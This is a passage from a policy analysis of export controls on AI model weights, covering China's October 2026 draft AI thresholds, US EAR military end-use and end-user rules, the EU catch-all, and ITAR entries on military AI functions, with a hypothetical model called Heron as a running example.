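The threshold also covers models with little military use. A studio could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that generates films, and 4E091 would have treated its weights like those of a model that writes cyberattacks, because the entry had no criterion that distinguished them.

### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed a control that uses compute as only one of several tests. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, for which exporters could apply for a license.

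The thresholds for AI appear in an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine South Reviews, went through them in detail. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a leading global level, which means a place in the top ten.

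Separate entries apply to models of any size, based on their training data. The draft would restrict models trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service, and would ban the export of those trained on its more sensitive "core data".

The three tests partly cover one another's gaps. If the parameter test counts every parameter, as published model sizes usually do, it would catch the mixture-of-experts model trained with only 6 × 10^24 operations. The ranking test catches strong models that are small and efficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the parameter threshold but is in the top ten, according to 荣. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. Of these four models, only ERNIE 5.0 would face a real restriction, because its developer has kept the weights private.

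For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the ministries proposed thresholds for performance. An agent technology would be restricted if it meets any of three sets of conditions:

| Function | Proposed thresholds |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 linked steps, with 80 percent accuracy in doing so and 90 percent success on the steps |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, and reaches 85 percent consistency |
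| Use of tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeeds 90 percent of the time when combining three or more |

These numbers are easier to reach than they look. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will finish a chain of 20 steps only about 12 percent of the time, assuming its failures are independent and it cannot retry. 荣 expected the thresholds to affect ordinary office agents from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot.

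Another entry is more military in character. To be covered, an agent technology must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least ten agents at once. It must also make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while directing at least ten units, and beat more than 90 percent of humans in standard games. A program that meets these conditions could fly drones or play StarCraft II. 荣 thought the entry might cover the decision-making engines behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing systems, but not the games themselves.

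The proposed ban on defense agents would move an agent's technology from the restricted list to the banned one if the agent reaches the high-performance thresholds and serves mainly or exclusively in critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. The same planning software could therefore get a license as an office assistant but not as part of a command system. The ban would do more to keep China's own military technology in the country than to stop foreign armed forces from adapting civilian products.

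The draft would also ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The ministry justified the malicious code ban by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defense industry and government systems, the state news agency Xinhua reported (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). These two entries come closer than the model thresholds to identifying a dangerous capability. Their scope will depend on whether officials apply them only to specialized tools or to every general-purpose model with the same capabilities.

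### Exclusions and the duty to register

According to 谢 and 黄, the ministry's main criterion is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Customers abroad could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, or run a light version on their own devices. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company could get an automatic license for low-risk cases such as its own overseas cloud. The ministry also promised automatic licenses for building computing centers and having chips made abroad, and for joint research and work on international standards.

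The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 财新网, reported that the ministry offers automatic licenses for models that developers open-source in the future. A developer could therefore release a restricted model to everyone in the world under an automatic license but would need an ordinary license to sell the same weights to one foreign company.

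The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on October 16. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases.

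The rule on foreign control fits a recent dispute. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be acquired by Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong said the case played a large part in pushing China toward these controls.

Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then open-sourced their technology and licensed it abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. In these two cases, the duty to register worked as a notification and did not delay the release. The public could comment on the draft until November 15. Two lawyers who took part in earlier consultations said companies mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

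### Does a place in the top ten measure capability?

A ranking has an advantage over a count of operations because somebody has to use or test the models to produce it. It also doesn't go out of date in the same way. If a new training method makes a small model as good as the largest ones, the small model rises in the ranking and the control applies to it, without officials having to change the threshold. The ministry plans to update the rest of the catalogue by hand and has promised to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced, according to its answers, published in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

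But the ranking test always covers ten models, however many are dangerous. If fifty models could help an attacker break into a navy's network, the test would leave forty of them uncontrolled. A model that falls from tenth to eleventh place because a competitor releases a better one becomes free to export, even though its capabilities have not changed. This makes little sense for a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign militaries.

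It makes more sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, and the catalogue has served that aim before. In a note to its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), CSET interpreted the addition of battery manufacturing in July 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and keeps others from "cherry-picking" its advanced technologies. The top ten is a reasonable guide to which models foreign companies would most want to buy.

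The result also depends on the choice of ranking. Some rankings are based on test scores, some on users' votes, and some on how much people use each model, which mostly measures popularity and price. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that all such measures track something related to capability but not identical to it, so they can give a badly distorted picture. Public rankings also omit models that their developers have never released, and a lab working for an army would have good reasons not to release its models.

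A capability assessment starts from a particular harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes one for biological weapons in which novices simulate the key steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and assessors measure how much the model raises their success rate. A military version could give two groups of junior analysts the same intercepted messages and let only one group use the model, to estimate how much it helps with that task. Leaderboards don't provide this estimate, and two models ranked next to each other could get very different results on such a test.

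The agent thresholds in the Chinese draft are nearer to such an assessment because they name functions and set success rates for them. An exporter would have to run the agent to learn whether it meets them. But a 90 percent success rate means little until someone decides how hard the tasks should be, and an agent that succeeds at booking hotels may fail at air defense. For now, China's Ministry of Commerce mainly asks companies that register to identify themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal, and it does not list test results among the required items.

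## Military end-use and end-user rules

With 4E091 gone, an American company that wants to send model weights abroad has to consider mainly who the buyer is and how the buyer will use them. Section 744.21 of the EAR covers military end uses and end users in general, and section 744.22 covers military intelligence. The intelligence rule matters much more for weights going to China, because the general rule applies there only to a short list of items.

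### The general military rule

BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that an item is at least partly for a military end use or a military end user in any of seven countries. For Russia and Belarus, the rule covers every item subject to the EAR. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items listed in Supplement No. 2 to Part 744.

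"Military end use" means building an item into a military product, or using an item that "supports or contributes to" designing, making, installing, running or repairing one. Military products are those on the US Munitions List and in certain entries on the Commerce list. Software that schedules tank repairs meets this definition, but software that plans meals for the tank crews probably doesn't, because meals are not military products.

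The term "military end user" covers the army, navy, marines, air force, coast guard, national guard and national police, and government intelligence organizations outside the armed forces. An army is a military end user whatever it buys, even if the product is a meal-planning tool. The term also covers anyone "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, which can include a private company.

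For China, the rule originally covered only military end uses. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added military end users and many more items.

The rules cover a military end user outside its own country only if BIS has listed it by name. They therefore cover an unlisted Chinese arms company in Shanghai but not its branch in Dubai. An exporter sending a listed item to that branch still needs a license if it knows the item will go on to China.

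### The military-intelligence rule

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* applies to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard. BIS names some of them, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU. In the countries that the rule covers, the names are only examples. (For all other countries, BIS says that one paragraph has the complete list, but the paragraph it cites is the one for Venezuela. This is evidently a numbering mistake.)

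A military-intelligence end use is the development, production, operation, upkeep or incorporation of military products to support a military-intelligence organization. Summarizing foreign newspapers doesn't qualify because it involves no military product. But the exporter still needs a license to send the newspaper software to the Intelligence Bureau, because the Bureau is a military-intelligence end user and a license is required if either the use or the user is covered.

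| | Military rule (744.21) | Military-intelligence rule (744.22) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |
| Items | Everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus; items in Supplement No. 2 for the others | Everything subject to the EAR |
| Review policy | Denial for Russia and Belarus, with case-by-case review for EAR99 food and medicine; presumption of denial for the others | Presumption of denial |

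China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian intelligence agency, so it falls under the general military rule. Under these two sections alone, an exporter of EAR99 weights would therefore need a license to sell to the army's intelligence bureau but not to the ministry. This difference is hard to justify, since a civilian spy agency may have at least as much use for a model that finds software flaws.

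### Are model weights on the list for China?

CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, last checked for updates on August 26, 2026, includes hydraulic fluids, cameras, lasers, magnetometers and marine boilers, but has no entry for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended Part 744 again when it removed 4E091 in November, but did not mention adding weights to the supplement in its summary of the changes.

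A few software entries come closer. Entry 4D993 includes software "allowing the automatic generation of 'source codes'", which fairly describes a model that writes programs. But the entry ends with "specially designed for real time processing equipment", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole entry or only its last item, operating systems. BIS also treated weights as technology when it created 4E091, and 4D993 covers only software. Heron's weights are therefore probably outside 4D993, though the company might want BIS to confirm this before selling to a Chinese army unit.

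Another entry, 5D992, covers some information security software. It might cover a product sold for protecting networks, but it is unlikely to cover a general model that can also do this. A specialized model is more likely to be on the list. For example, if a company adapts Heron to steer aircraft, the adapted model might fall under 7D994, which covers navigation and avionics software.

The list includes computers above a fairly modest level of performance, so a company may need a license to sell a server to a Chinese army unit but not to sell the unit the weights of a general-purpose model to run on it.

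BIS can extend the list. In August 2026, it relaxed its controls on small drones, raising the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours. It kept the military end-use and end-user controls on those drones and added entries for them and their software to Supplement No. 2. BIS could have done the same for closed weights when it gave up the worldwide license requirement. That would have kept a license requirement for sales to the Chinese military without imposing one on banks and freight companies.

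### What an exporter has to know

Both rules depend on what the exporter knows at the time of the export. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so an exporter can violate the rules without being certain that its customer works for an army. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded the facts or avoided learning them.

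Red flags can give an exporter knowledge of a military end use or end user in what would otherwise be an ordinary sale. For model weights, a red flag might be a customer that describes itself as a logistics company but wants the model installed on a network with no internet connection at an address inside a naval base. If the seller can't resolve the red flag before shipping, it should either apply for a license or decline the sale.

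BIS published more detailed guidance for companies in June 2020 and updated it in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). An exporter dealing with a body under China's defense ministry, such as a military hospital (BIS's example), should find out whether that body belongs to the armed services or develops, produces, maintains or uses military items, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues FAQs Relating to the Military End Use/User Rules*. BIS also said that "national police" does not include provincial or municipal forces, so the rules treat software for a city police department differently from software for the national police.

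The law firm WilmerHale argued in *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* (2020) that BIS had effectively deputized companies to identify risky customers. This is a fair description, and the arrangement makes some sense, since the seller talks to the customer and BIS usually doesn't. But the seller also wants the sale and has no power to search anyone's offices.

### Letters and lists

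Under both sections, BIS can also tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports because of an "unacceptable risk" of military or military-intelligence use. It can do this with a letter to one company or a notice in the Federal Register. Under the general military rule, an official can give the notice orally, as long as BIS follows up in writing within two working days.

For China, the general military rule covers only listed items, but the same section lets BIS impose a license requirement on "any item" by sending an is-informed letter. BIS could therefore require the company in Oregon to get a license before selling Heron to Chinese military end users, without first adding model weights to Supplement No. 2. The company would have to comply even if it disagreed about the risk.

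Commerce can issue a letter quickly, and the letter can cover a product that no one anticipated when writing the regulations. But it binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally capable model can keep selling until it gets its own letter. Mayer Brown reported that Commerce relied partly on the military-intelligence rule for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

BIS keeps two public lists of risky customers. The Entity List covers organizations that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, or are at significant risk of doing so. Each entry has its own license requirement and review policy, and many require a license for everything subject to the EAR. The company needs a license to send Heron's weights to a customer with such an entry, even if the customer has no military ties.

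The Military End-User List is weaker. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*, exporting to a company on it requires a license only for items in Supplement No. 2, so listing a Chinese arms maker there does not stop it from buying EAR99 weights. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on both lists. Neither list includes every military end user in the countries the rules cover, so an exporter can't assume that an unlisted Chinese customer isn't one.

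### Help from Americans

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts US persons' activities as well as their shipments. US persons include American companies, as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the section covers support for military-intelligence end uses and end users in the same countries as section 744.22. BIS added this restriction in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Support includes shipping an item between two foreign countries, even if the item is not subject to the EAR, and performing a contract or service that may assist the end user.

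This matters for AI because much of the help a military needs with a model is work by skilled people. Suppose an American engineer in Singapore helps the GRU fine-tune an open-weight model. The published weights are outside the EAR, but the engineer still needs a license for the work. If she does the same work for a Chinese infantry brigade, she doesn't need a license under section 744.6, which covers weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence but not ordinary military uses. The State Department's arms regulations have separate rules on such help.

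### Two expansions that are not in force

In July 2024, BIS proposed to widen most of these rules. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) would have revised the military and military-intelligence controls and added a category of "military-support end users". A companion proposal dealt with foreign security services and with Americans who support them. BIS also proposed to extend the general military rule from the items in Supplement No. 2 to everything subject to the EAR, which would have covered closed model weights without mentioning AI.

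BIS has not adopted the proposals. The section headings in CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy*, last checked in July 2026, include nothing on military-support end users, and section 744.22 still covers only military intelligence.

The other expansion became law but was in force for only about six weeks. Previously, listing a parent company did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through one of them. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule covered indirect ownership and added together the shares of different listed owners. If one company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a software firm and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers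 the firm even though neither owner controls it alone.

BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was to last a year, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. Until then, the company in Oregon may sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm, as long as it doesn't know that the weights will go on to the parent or to another prohibited user, though the ownership link is still a good reason to ask whether they will.

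### The guidance on training models for others

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS also published BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement deals with people who help someone else train a model. BIS found that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It warned that existing rules may already require a license for:

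- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else who will use them to train models for a company based in those places;
- changing the use or user of chips already abroad so that they train such models;
- work by a US person that may assist such training.

A data center in Malaysia might buy chips to serve local banks and, two years later, rent them to a Chinese AI company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which can require a license even though the chips stay in the same building.

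It is less clear what the data center has to know. Each item on BIS's list mentions only knowing that the training is for a company from one of these places, but the sentence introducing the list also requires knowing that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Read together, they require both, so a provider that trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer does not need a license on this ground.

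WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argued that the guidance, though not a regulation, gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. This seems partly right, since a cloud provider can't easily claim after the guidance that it never thought about military intelligence. But BIS found only that such training has the "potential" to enable military uses, which is weaker than a high probability, so it would still need evidence about the particular customer. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to rely more on the high-probability standard, so a cautious provider might turn such customers away without waiting to find out whether they meet it.

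BIS also told chip exporters to look more closely at data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. If each chip takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 10 megawatts can run about 6,700 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for the 25,000-chip cluster, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks. The threshold therefore covers sites that could train a large model, though a company could divide the work among several smaller sites.

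The statement covers chips and services but not finished weights. Anyone who breaks the rules it describes risks civil or criminal penalties. BIS may also add a foreign company to the Entity List for training such models, even if the company has not violated the EAR.

### An army office, a university and a targeting model

Suppose that a logistics office of the Chinese army wants a copy of Heron to answer staff questions and draft delivery schedules. The office is a military end user because it is part of the army, whatever supplies it delivers. Planning the supply of spare parts for missile launchers would also be a military end use. But Heron's weights are not in Supplement No. 2, and the office is not an intelligence organization, so neither section requires a license. The company would need one only if BIS had sent it a letter or put the office on the Entity List. If the office belonged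 to the Russian army, the company would need a license under the general military rule, and BIS would refuse the application.

This gap matters even for uses that are far from weapons, such as a chatbot in a supply office, because the company sends the same weights file for any use. An army that receives the weights to manage deliveries can copy them to its cyber unit the same day.

A university is harder to classify. Suppose one in Xi'an has 30,000 students, a well-known medical school and one laboratory that designs missile guidance under an army contract. The laboratory's work supports the development of a military product. BIS's definition of a military end user sets no minimum share of military work, so on a literal reading one contract might be enough to cover the whole university. A more natural reading is that the exporter should look at the department that will receive the item and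 how easily the item could move to the laboratory. On that reading, a microscope fixed in place at the medical school would be fairly safe to export, but model weights on the university's shared servers would not be, because the laboratory could easily get them.

For Heron, the university's status matters less than it would for a laser or a camera, because the weights aren't on the list for China. But if the army's Intelligence Bureau pays the university to adapt Heron and will receive the adapted model, the company needs a license, because the weights are at least partly for a military-intelligence end user. If the bureau will receive only written reports, the case is less clear, because the university would be the model's only user and the work might not involve any military product.

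Finally, suppose the company sells Heron to a Chinese mapping business, which uses it to find roads in satellite photographs. A year later, the business fine-tunes it to find artillery targets for the army. If there were no red flags at the time of the sale, the company has not violated either rule, because both depend on what it knew then.

The mapping business may have violated American law if it gave the adapted model to an artillery reconnaissance unit. A reconnaissance organization of the armed services is a military-intelligence end user, although an ordinary gun battery would not be, and the rule also covers transfers within China. The difference between the two units matters little in practice, because American officials can't inspect the business and could probably only add it to the Entity List after the army had the model.

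If the Oregon company learns about the reconnaissance unit after the sale, it can't send an updated version of Heron for the unit's use without a license, and its engineers can't help with the fine-tuning. Either restriction would hurt a customer that depends on regular updates but would have little effect on one that is satisfied with last year's model.

### The European rule

The European Union has its own military catch-all in Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. It covers items not on the EU's control list that are exported to a country under an arms embargo. The exporter needs permission if its national authority has told it that the items are or may be for a military end use. If the exporter itself knows of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require permission.

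Unlike the US rule for China, Article 4 is not limited to a short list of items, so model weights could qualify. But it covers fewer uses and has no separate category of military end users. The main military uses it covers are building an item into a military product and using equipment to develop, produce or maintain one. A European company could therefore sell an army office a chatbot for writing delivery schedules without triggering Article 4, even in a country under an arms embargo. If the buyer wanted to build the model into a drone's targeting system, the article could apply. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, and it is disputed whether that is enough for Article 4.

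### Can an exporter find out who the end user is?

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Critics of end-user controls argue that this makes it impossible to know who the end user is. A private software firm with no military customers today may later win an army contract, and it may be owned through several funds that a foreign seller can't trace. Companies complained to BIS about opaque ownership when it expanded the military rule in April 2020, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Issues New Export Control Guidance*.

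BIS drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing in the 2020 rule that China's "widespread civil-military integration" was a reason for exporters to investigate more carefully. This argument has some merit, since the law does not require certainty and many military end users, such as the army, are easy to identify. Listing a company also makes things harder for it even when it can get around the restriction. It has to find an intermediary, pay for the risk and do without the manufacturer's support, and the intermediary may end up on a list too.

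Kharon, a firm that sells research on companies and their owners, reports that in 2021 the supplier Haucore provided a laser diode to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. BIS had put the academy on the Entity List the year before. The listing did not stop the institute from finding a supplier, but researchers found the deal, and anyone who now sells lasers to Haucore has reason to ask where they are going.

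The argument about costs works better for hardware than for weights. A laboratory needs more diodes next year, and a data center needs thousands of chips, so an intermediary has to deceive suppliers repeatedly and may get caught. An intermediary seeking weights has to succeed only once, because the buyer then has a complete copy that needs no spare parts and can be duplicated at almost no cost. Due diligence might still stop a careless buyer, and it works better when the customer needs updates or help from the developer, but it is unlikely to stop a patient intelligence service with a convincing front company.

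For chips, BIS has started to rely less on knowing the customer's purpose. The November 2026 rule on data centers depends on where the computing customers are headquartered, whether or not they work for a military. A customer's headquarters is easier to check than its intentions, but the rule also covers many companies with no military connection. For that reason, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It will review the other applications case by case. Morrison Foerster noted that data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

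## AI models built for defense under the US arms regulations

The end-use rules cover civilian products that go to military buyers. If the product itself is military, the State Department's arms regulations (ITAR) usually apply instead, and the buyer matters less. An American company needs permission to send an item on the Munitions List to almost any foreign country, including close allies. The State Department's policy is to refuse permission for China and Russia. The arms regulations have no equivalent of EAR99, the Commerce category for items that usually need no license. A company that makes defense articles also has to register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, even if it sells only to the US Army.

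The arms regulations are also stricter about foreign employees. Suppose a company shows controlled information to an engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become a Canadian. The EAR treats this as an export to Canada, but ITAR treats it as an export to both Canada and China, because the State Department counts every citizenship a person has held. The department fined Precision Castparts, an aerospace parts maker in Oregon, $3 million after a subsidiary shared technical data with employees from Mexico, Bhutan and four other countries, according to Communications Daily's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC)*. No published penalty seems to have involved an AI model.

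### Articles, data and services

A defense article is any item or technical data that the Munitions List designates, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the definitions. Stanford University's *Export Controls Decision Tree* defines technical data as information "required for the design, development, production" or use of a defense article, which can include blueprints, photographs or instructions. Technical data doesn't include information in the public domain or general principles that schools commonly teach.

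Software also counts as technical data if it is "directly related" to a defense article, a phrase the regulations don't define. Most software on the Munitions List is covered this way. The missile category's entries don't mention code, but its last paragraph covers technical data directly related to anything in the category. The other weapons categories have similar paragraphs.

The US arms regulations (ITAR) don't mention model weights either. Under the EAR, whether weights are software or technology can matter a lot, because some entries cover only one of them. Under ITAR both are technical data, though the tests differ slightly. Software has to be directly related to a defense article, and other information has to be required for making, using or maintaining one.

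A defense service means helping a foreign person design, make, repair or use a defense article, or giving foreign forces military training. An American can provide one in a conversation, without sending a file.

Some military AI is not covered by ITAR. For example, an unarmed, unarmored army truck is on the Commerce Control List, and so is a model specially designed to predict when the truck's engine will fail.

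### When is software "specially designed"?

Many entries cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for a weapon or another military product. Under the eCFR's *Specially designed*, an item can meet this test because its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function or performance in the entry. It can also meet the test simply as a part, accessory or piece of software "for use in or with a defense article". That would cover a great many ordinary products, so the regulation releases a part or piece of software if any of these is true:

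- The State Department has already ruled that it falls under the EAR.
- It is a screw, a washer, a wire or a similarly simple part.
- It has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as an item used in a product that is in production and not on the Munitions List.
- Its developer knew that it would be for use with both listed and unlisted products.
- Its developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

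To rely on either of the last two releases, the developer needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. Without them, a company can't use either release, even if it built a general-purpose product.

If a missile manufacturer buys Heron to write test reports, Heron stays off the Munitions List because the Oregon company's records show that it developed the model for general use. If the Oregon company then trains a version of Heron to steer the missile, its records will show that it developed that version for one listed weapon. None of the releases applies to that version, because no civilian product does the same job.

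Before the government adopted this definition, an item became a defense article if anyone modified it "in any way, even minimally" for a military product, as the National Law Review put it. Some lawyers still use similar terms. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, from March 2026, describes the rule as covering AI systems "configured, adapted, or modified" for a listed article. Following that description is a cautious policy for a company, but the description omits the definition's releases.

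### Entries that describe what AI does

Hinckley Allen (2023) noted that the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear on the Munitions List, but that the list can still cover products containing it. The eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, current to July 2026, has many entries for functions that AI can perform:

| Entry | What it covers | What the test turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance, IV(h)(1) | Guidance systems "specially designed" for listed missiles, bombs and torpedoes | Design |
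| Uncrewed ships, VI(f)(4) | Control systems with "on-board, autonomous perception and decision-making" for navigating safely | Function |
| Evading threats, VIII(h)(8) | Flight control that changes course without a pilot "to minimize risk caused by hostile threats" | Function |
| Drone swarms, VIII(h)(12) | Control systems for drones that avoid each other, fly in formation and adapt in real time, "or, if weaponized, coordinate targeting" | Function |
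| Simulation, IX(b)(4) | Software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management or the effects of weapons | Function |
| Radar target recognition, XI(a)(3)(xxii) | Radar that tells targets apart by structure ("tank versus car") at a resolution finer than 0.3 meters | Function and performance |
| Signals intelligence, XI(b) | Software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyzes radio and other electromagnetic signals | Design and function |
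| Fire control, XII(a)(1) | "Fire control systems", which help aim and fire weapons | Function |
| Target recognition in images, XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral systems with "automated classification or identification of military or intelligence targets" | Function |

When an entry defines an item only by its function, proof of civilian intentions doesn't help. Suppose a farm equipment company builds crop-spraying drones that keep formation, avoid one another and redistribute the work when the wind changes or one of them breaks down. The swarm entry requires adaptation to changes in the "operational/threat environment". If a change in the wind counts as operational, the control system is a defense article, even though the company built it for farming. The company could argue that the phrase refers to military operations, but the entry doesn't include that limit. Drones in a light show are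 easier to place outside the entry, because they usually follow preplanned routes.

The simulation entry is better read as covering only simulators, since it appears under that heading in a category for military training equipment. Read literally, it would put almost every good chatbot on the Munitions List, because a model like Heron can play a staff officer in an imaginary battle and so "can be used" to simulate battle management. The government seems to favor the narrower reading. Commerce treated Anthropic's models as subject to the EAR in June 2026, which it could not have done if they were on the Munitions List.

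The freight company wanted Heron adapted to sort intercepted radio traffic. The general model is EAR99, but the adapted version might be software specially designed for intelligence purposes. If so, the Oregon company would have created a defense article by doing what its customer asked, and would need the State Department's permission to deliver it.

For some items, jurisdiction depends on who paid for the development. The list covers new electronic equipment and systems that the Defense Department funds, unless they are already in production, the State Department has ruled that they fall under the EAR, or the contract identifies them as for both civil and military use. This entry probably does not cover a model on its own, since it mentions "equipment or systems" while the signals intelligence entry also names software.

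The State Department revised the US Munitions List in 2025 but did not add a general entry for AI models. The final rule took effect on September 15 (Crowell & Moring, *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept 15 2025 Updating ITAR*, 2025). In its January notice in the Federal Register (2025), the department had explained that how a ground vehicle is controlled is "irrelevant" to its classification. An armed four-legged robot is therefore classified like any other ground vehicle, and adding an AI driver to an unarmed delivery robot does not make it a weapon.

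### The 2020 control on geospatial software

Commerce had its own early control on a particular kind of AI. Its 0Y521 series is a temporary home for items that BIS wants to control before it has a permanent entry for them. In January 2020, BIS used the series for software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyze satellite and aerial pictures automatically. The software had to do all of the following:

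- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface;
- adjust the marked examples to a common scale, color and rotation;
- train the network to detect the object;
- use the trained network to find the object in other pictures.

Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada. Listings in the series last a year unless BIS extends them, and BIS extended this one in 2021 and 2022.

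Like 4E091, this was an item-based control, but it was much narrower and had no compute threshold. Unlike the Munitions List entries on target recognition, it had no military criterion, so it could cover a program that counted cars outside supermarkets as well as one that counted tanks.

The entry's precise wording made it easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A developer could avoid it by removing the graphical interface and having users mark objects in a separate program. Since the entry required all four functions, it didn't cover a trained network sold without the tool that trained it. Heron can interpret satellite photographs, probably better than most networks trained with such tools in 2020, but the entry would not have covered it.

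### Asking the State Department for a ruling

A company normally decides for itself whether its product is on the Munitions List. If it is unsure, it can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, which settles whether ITAR or the EAR applies. State consults Defense, Commerce and other agencies before deciding. If State has not decided after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster processing. An applicant who disagrees with the result can appeal within the department.

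The applicant submits a form describing the product, its technical specifications, and its development and funding history, usually with brochures, contracts, and sales figures for civilian and military customers. For an AI model, the training data may be the most revealing evidence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* argues that people build their goals for a model into the data as they select and label it. For example, a company that paid people to label 40,000 pictures of tanks would have difficulty arguing that it had no military use in mind.

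The procedure doesn't require anyone to test the product. An applicant may include test results, and reviewers may ask technical questions, but the agencies work mainly from documents. This is sensible for an entry about design, because running a model won't show what its developer intended. But to apply a functional entry, such as the one on swarms, the agencies have to know what the product does, and they rely largely on the applicant's description.

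The regulations also allow the State Department to designate an article that gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage", even if no existing entry describes it. To apply this standard to a general-purpose AI model such as Heron, officials would need to find out how much the model helps an army or an intelligence service. The department does not appear to have used the standard for such a model.

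An item's intended use after export doesn't by itself decide whether the US arms regulations cover it. For example, a seller needs State Department permission to export a missile guidance computer even if the buyer is a museum in Madrid that wants it for an exhibition.

### A model trained from scratch to guide a munition

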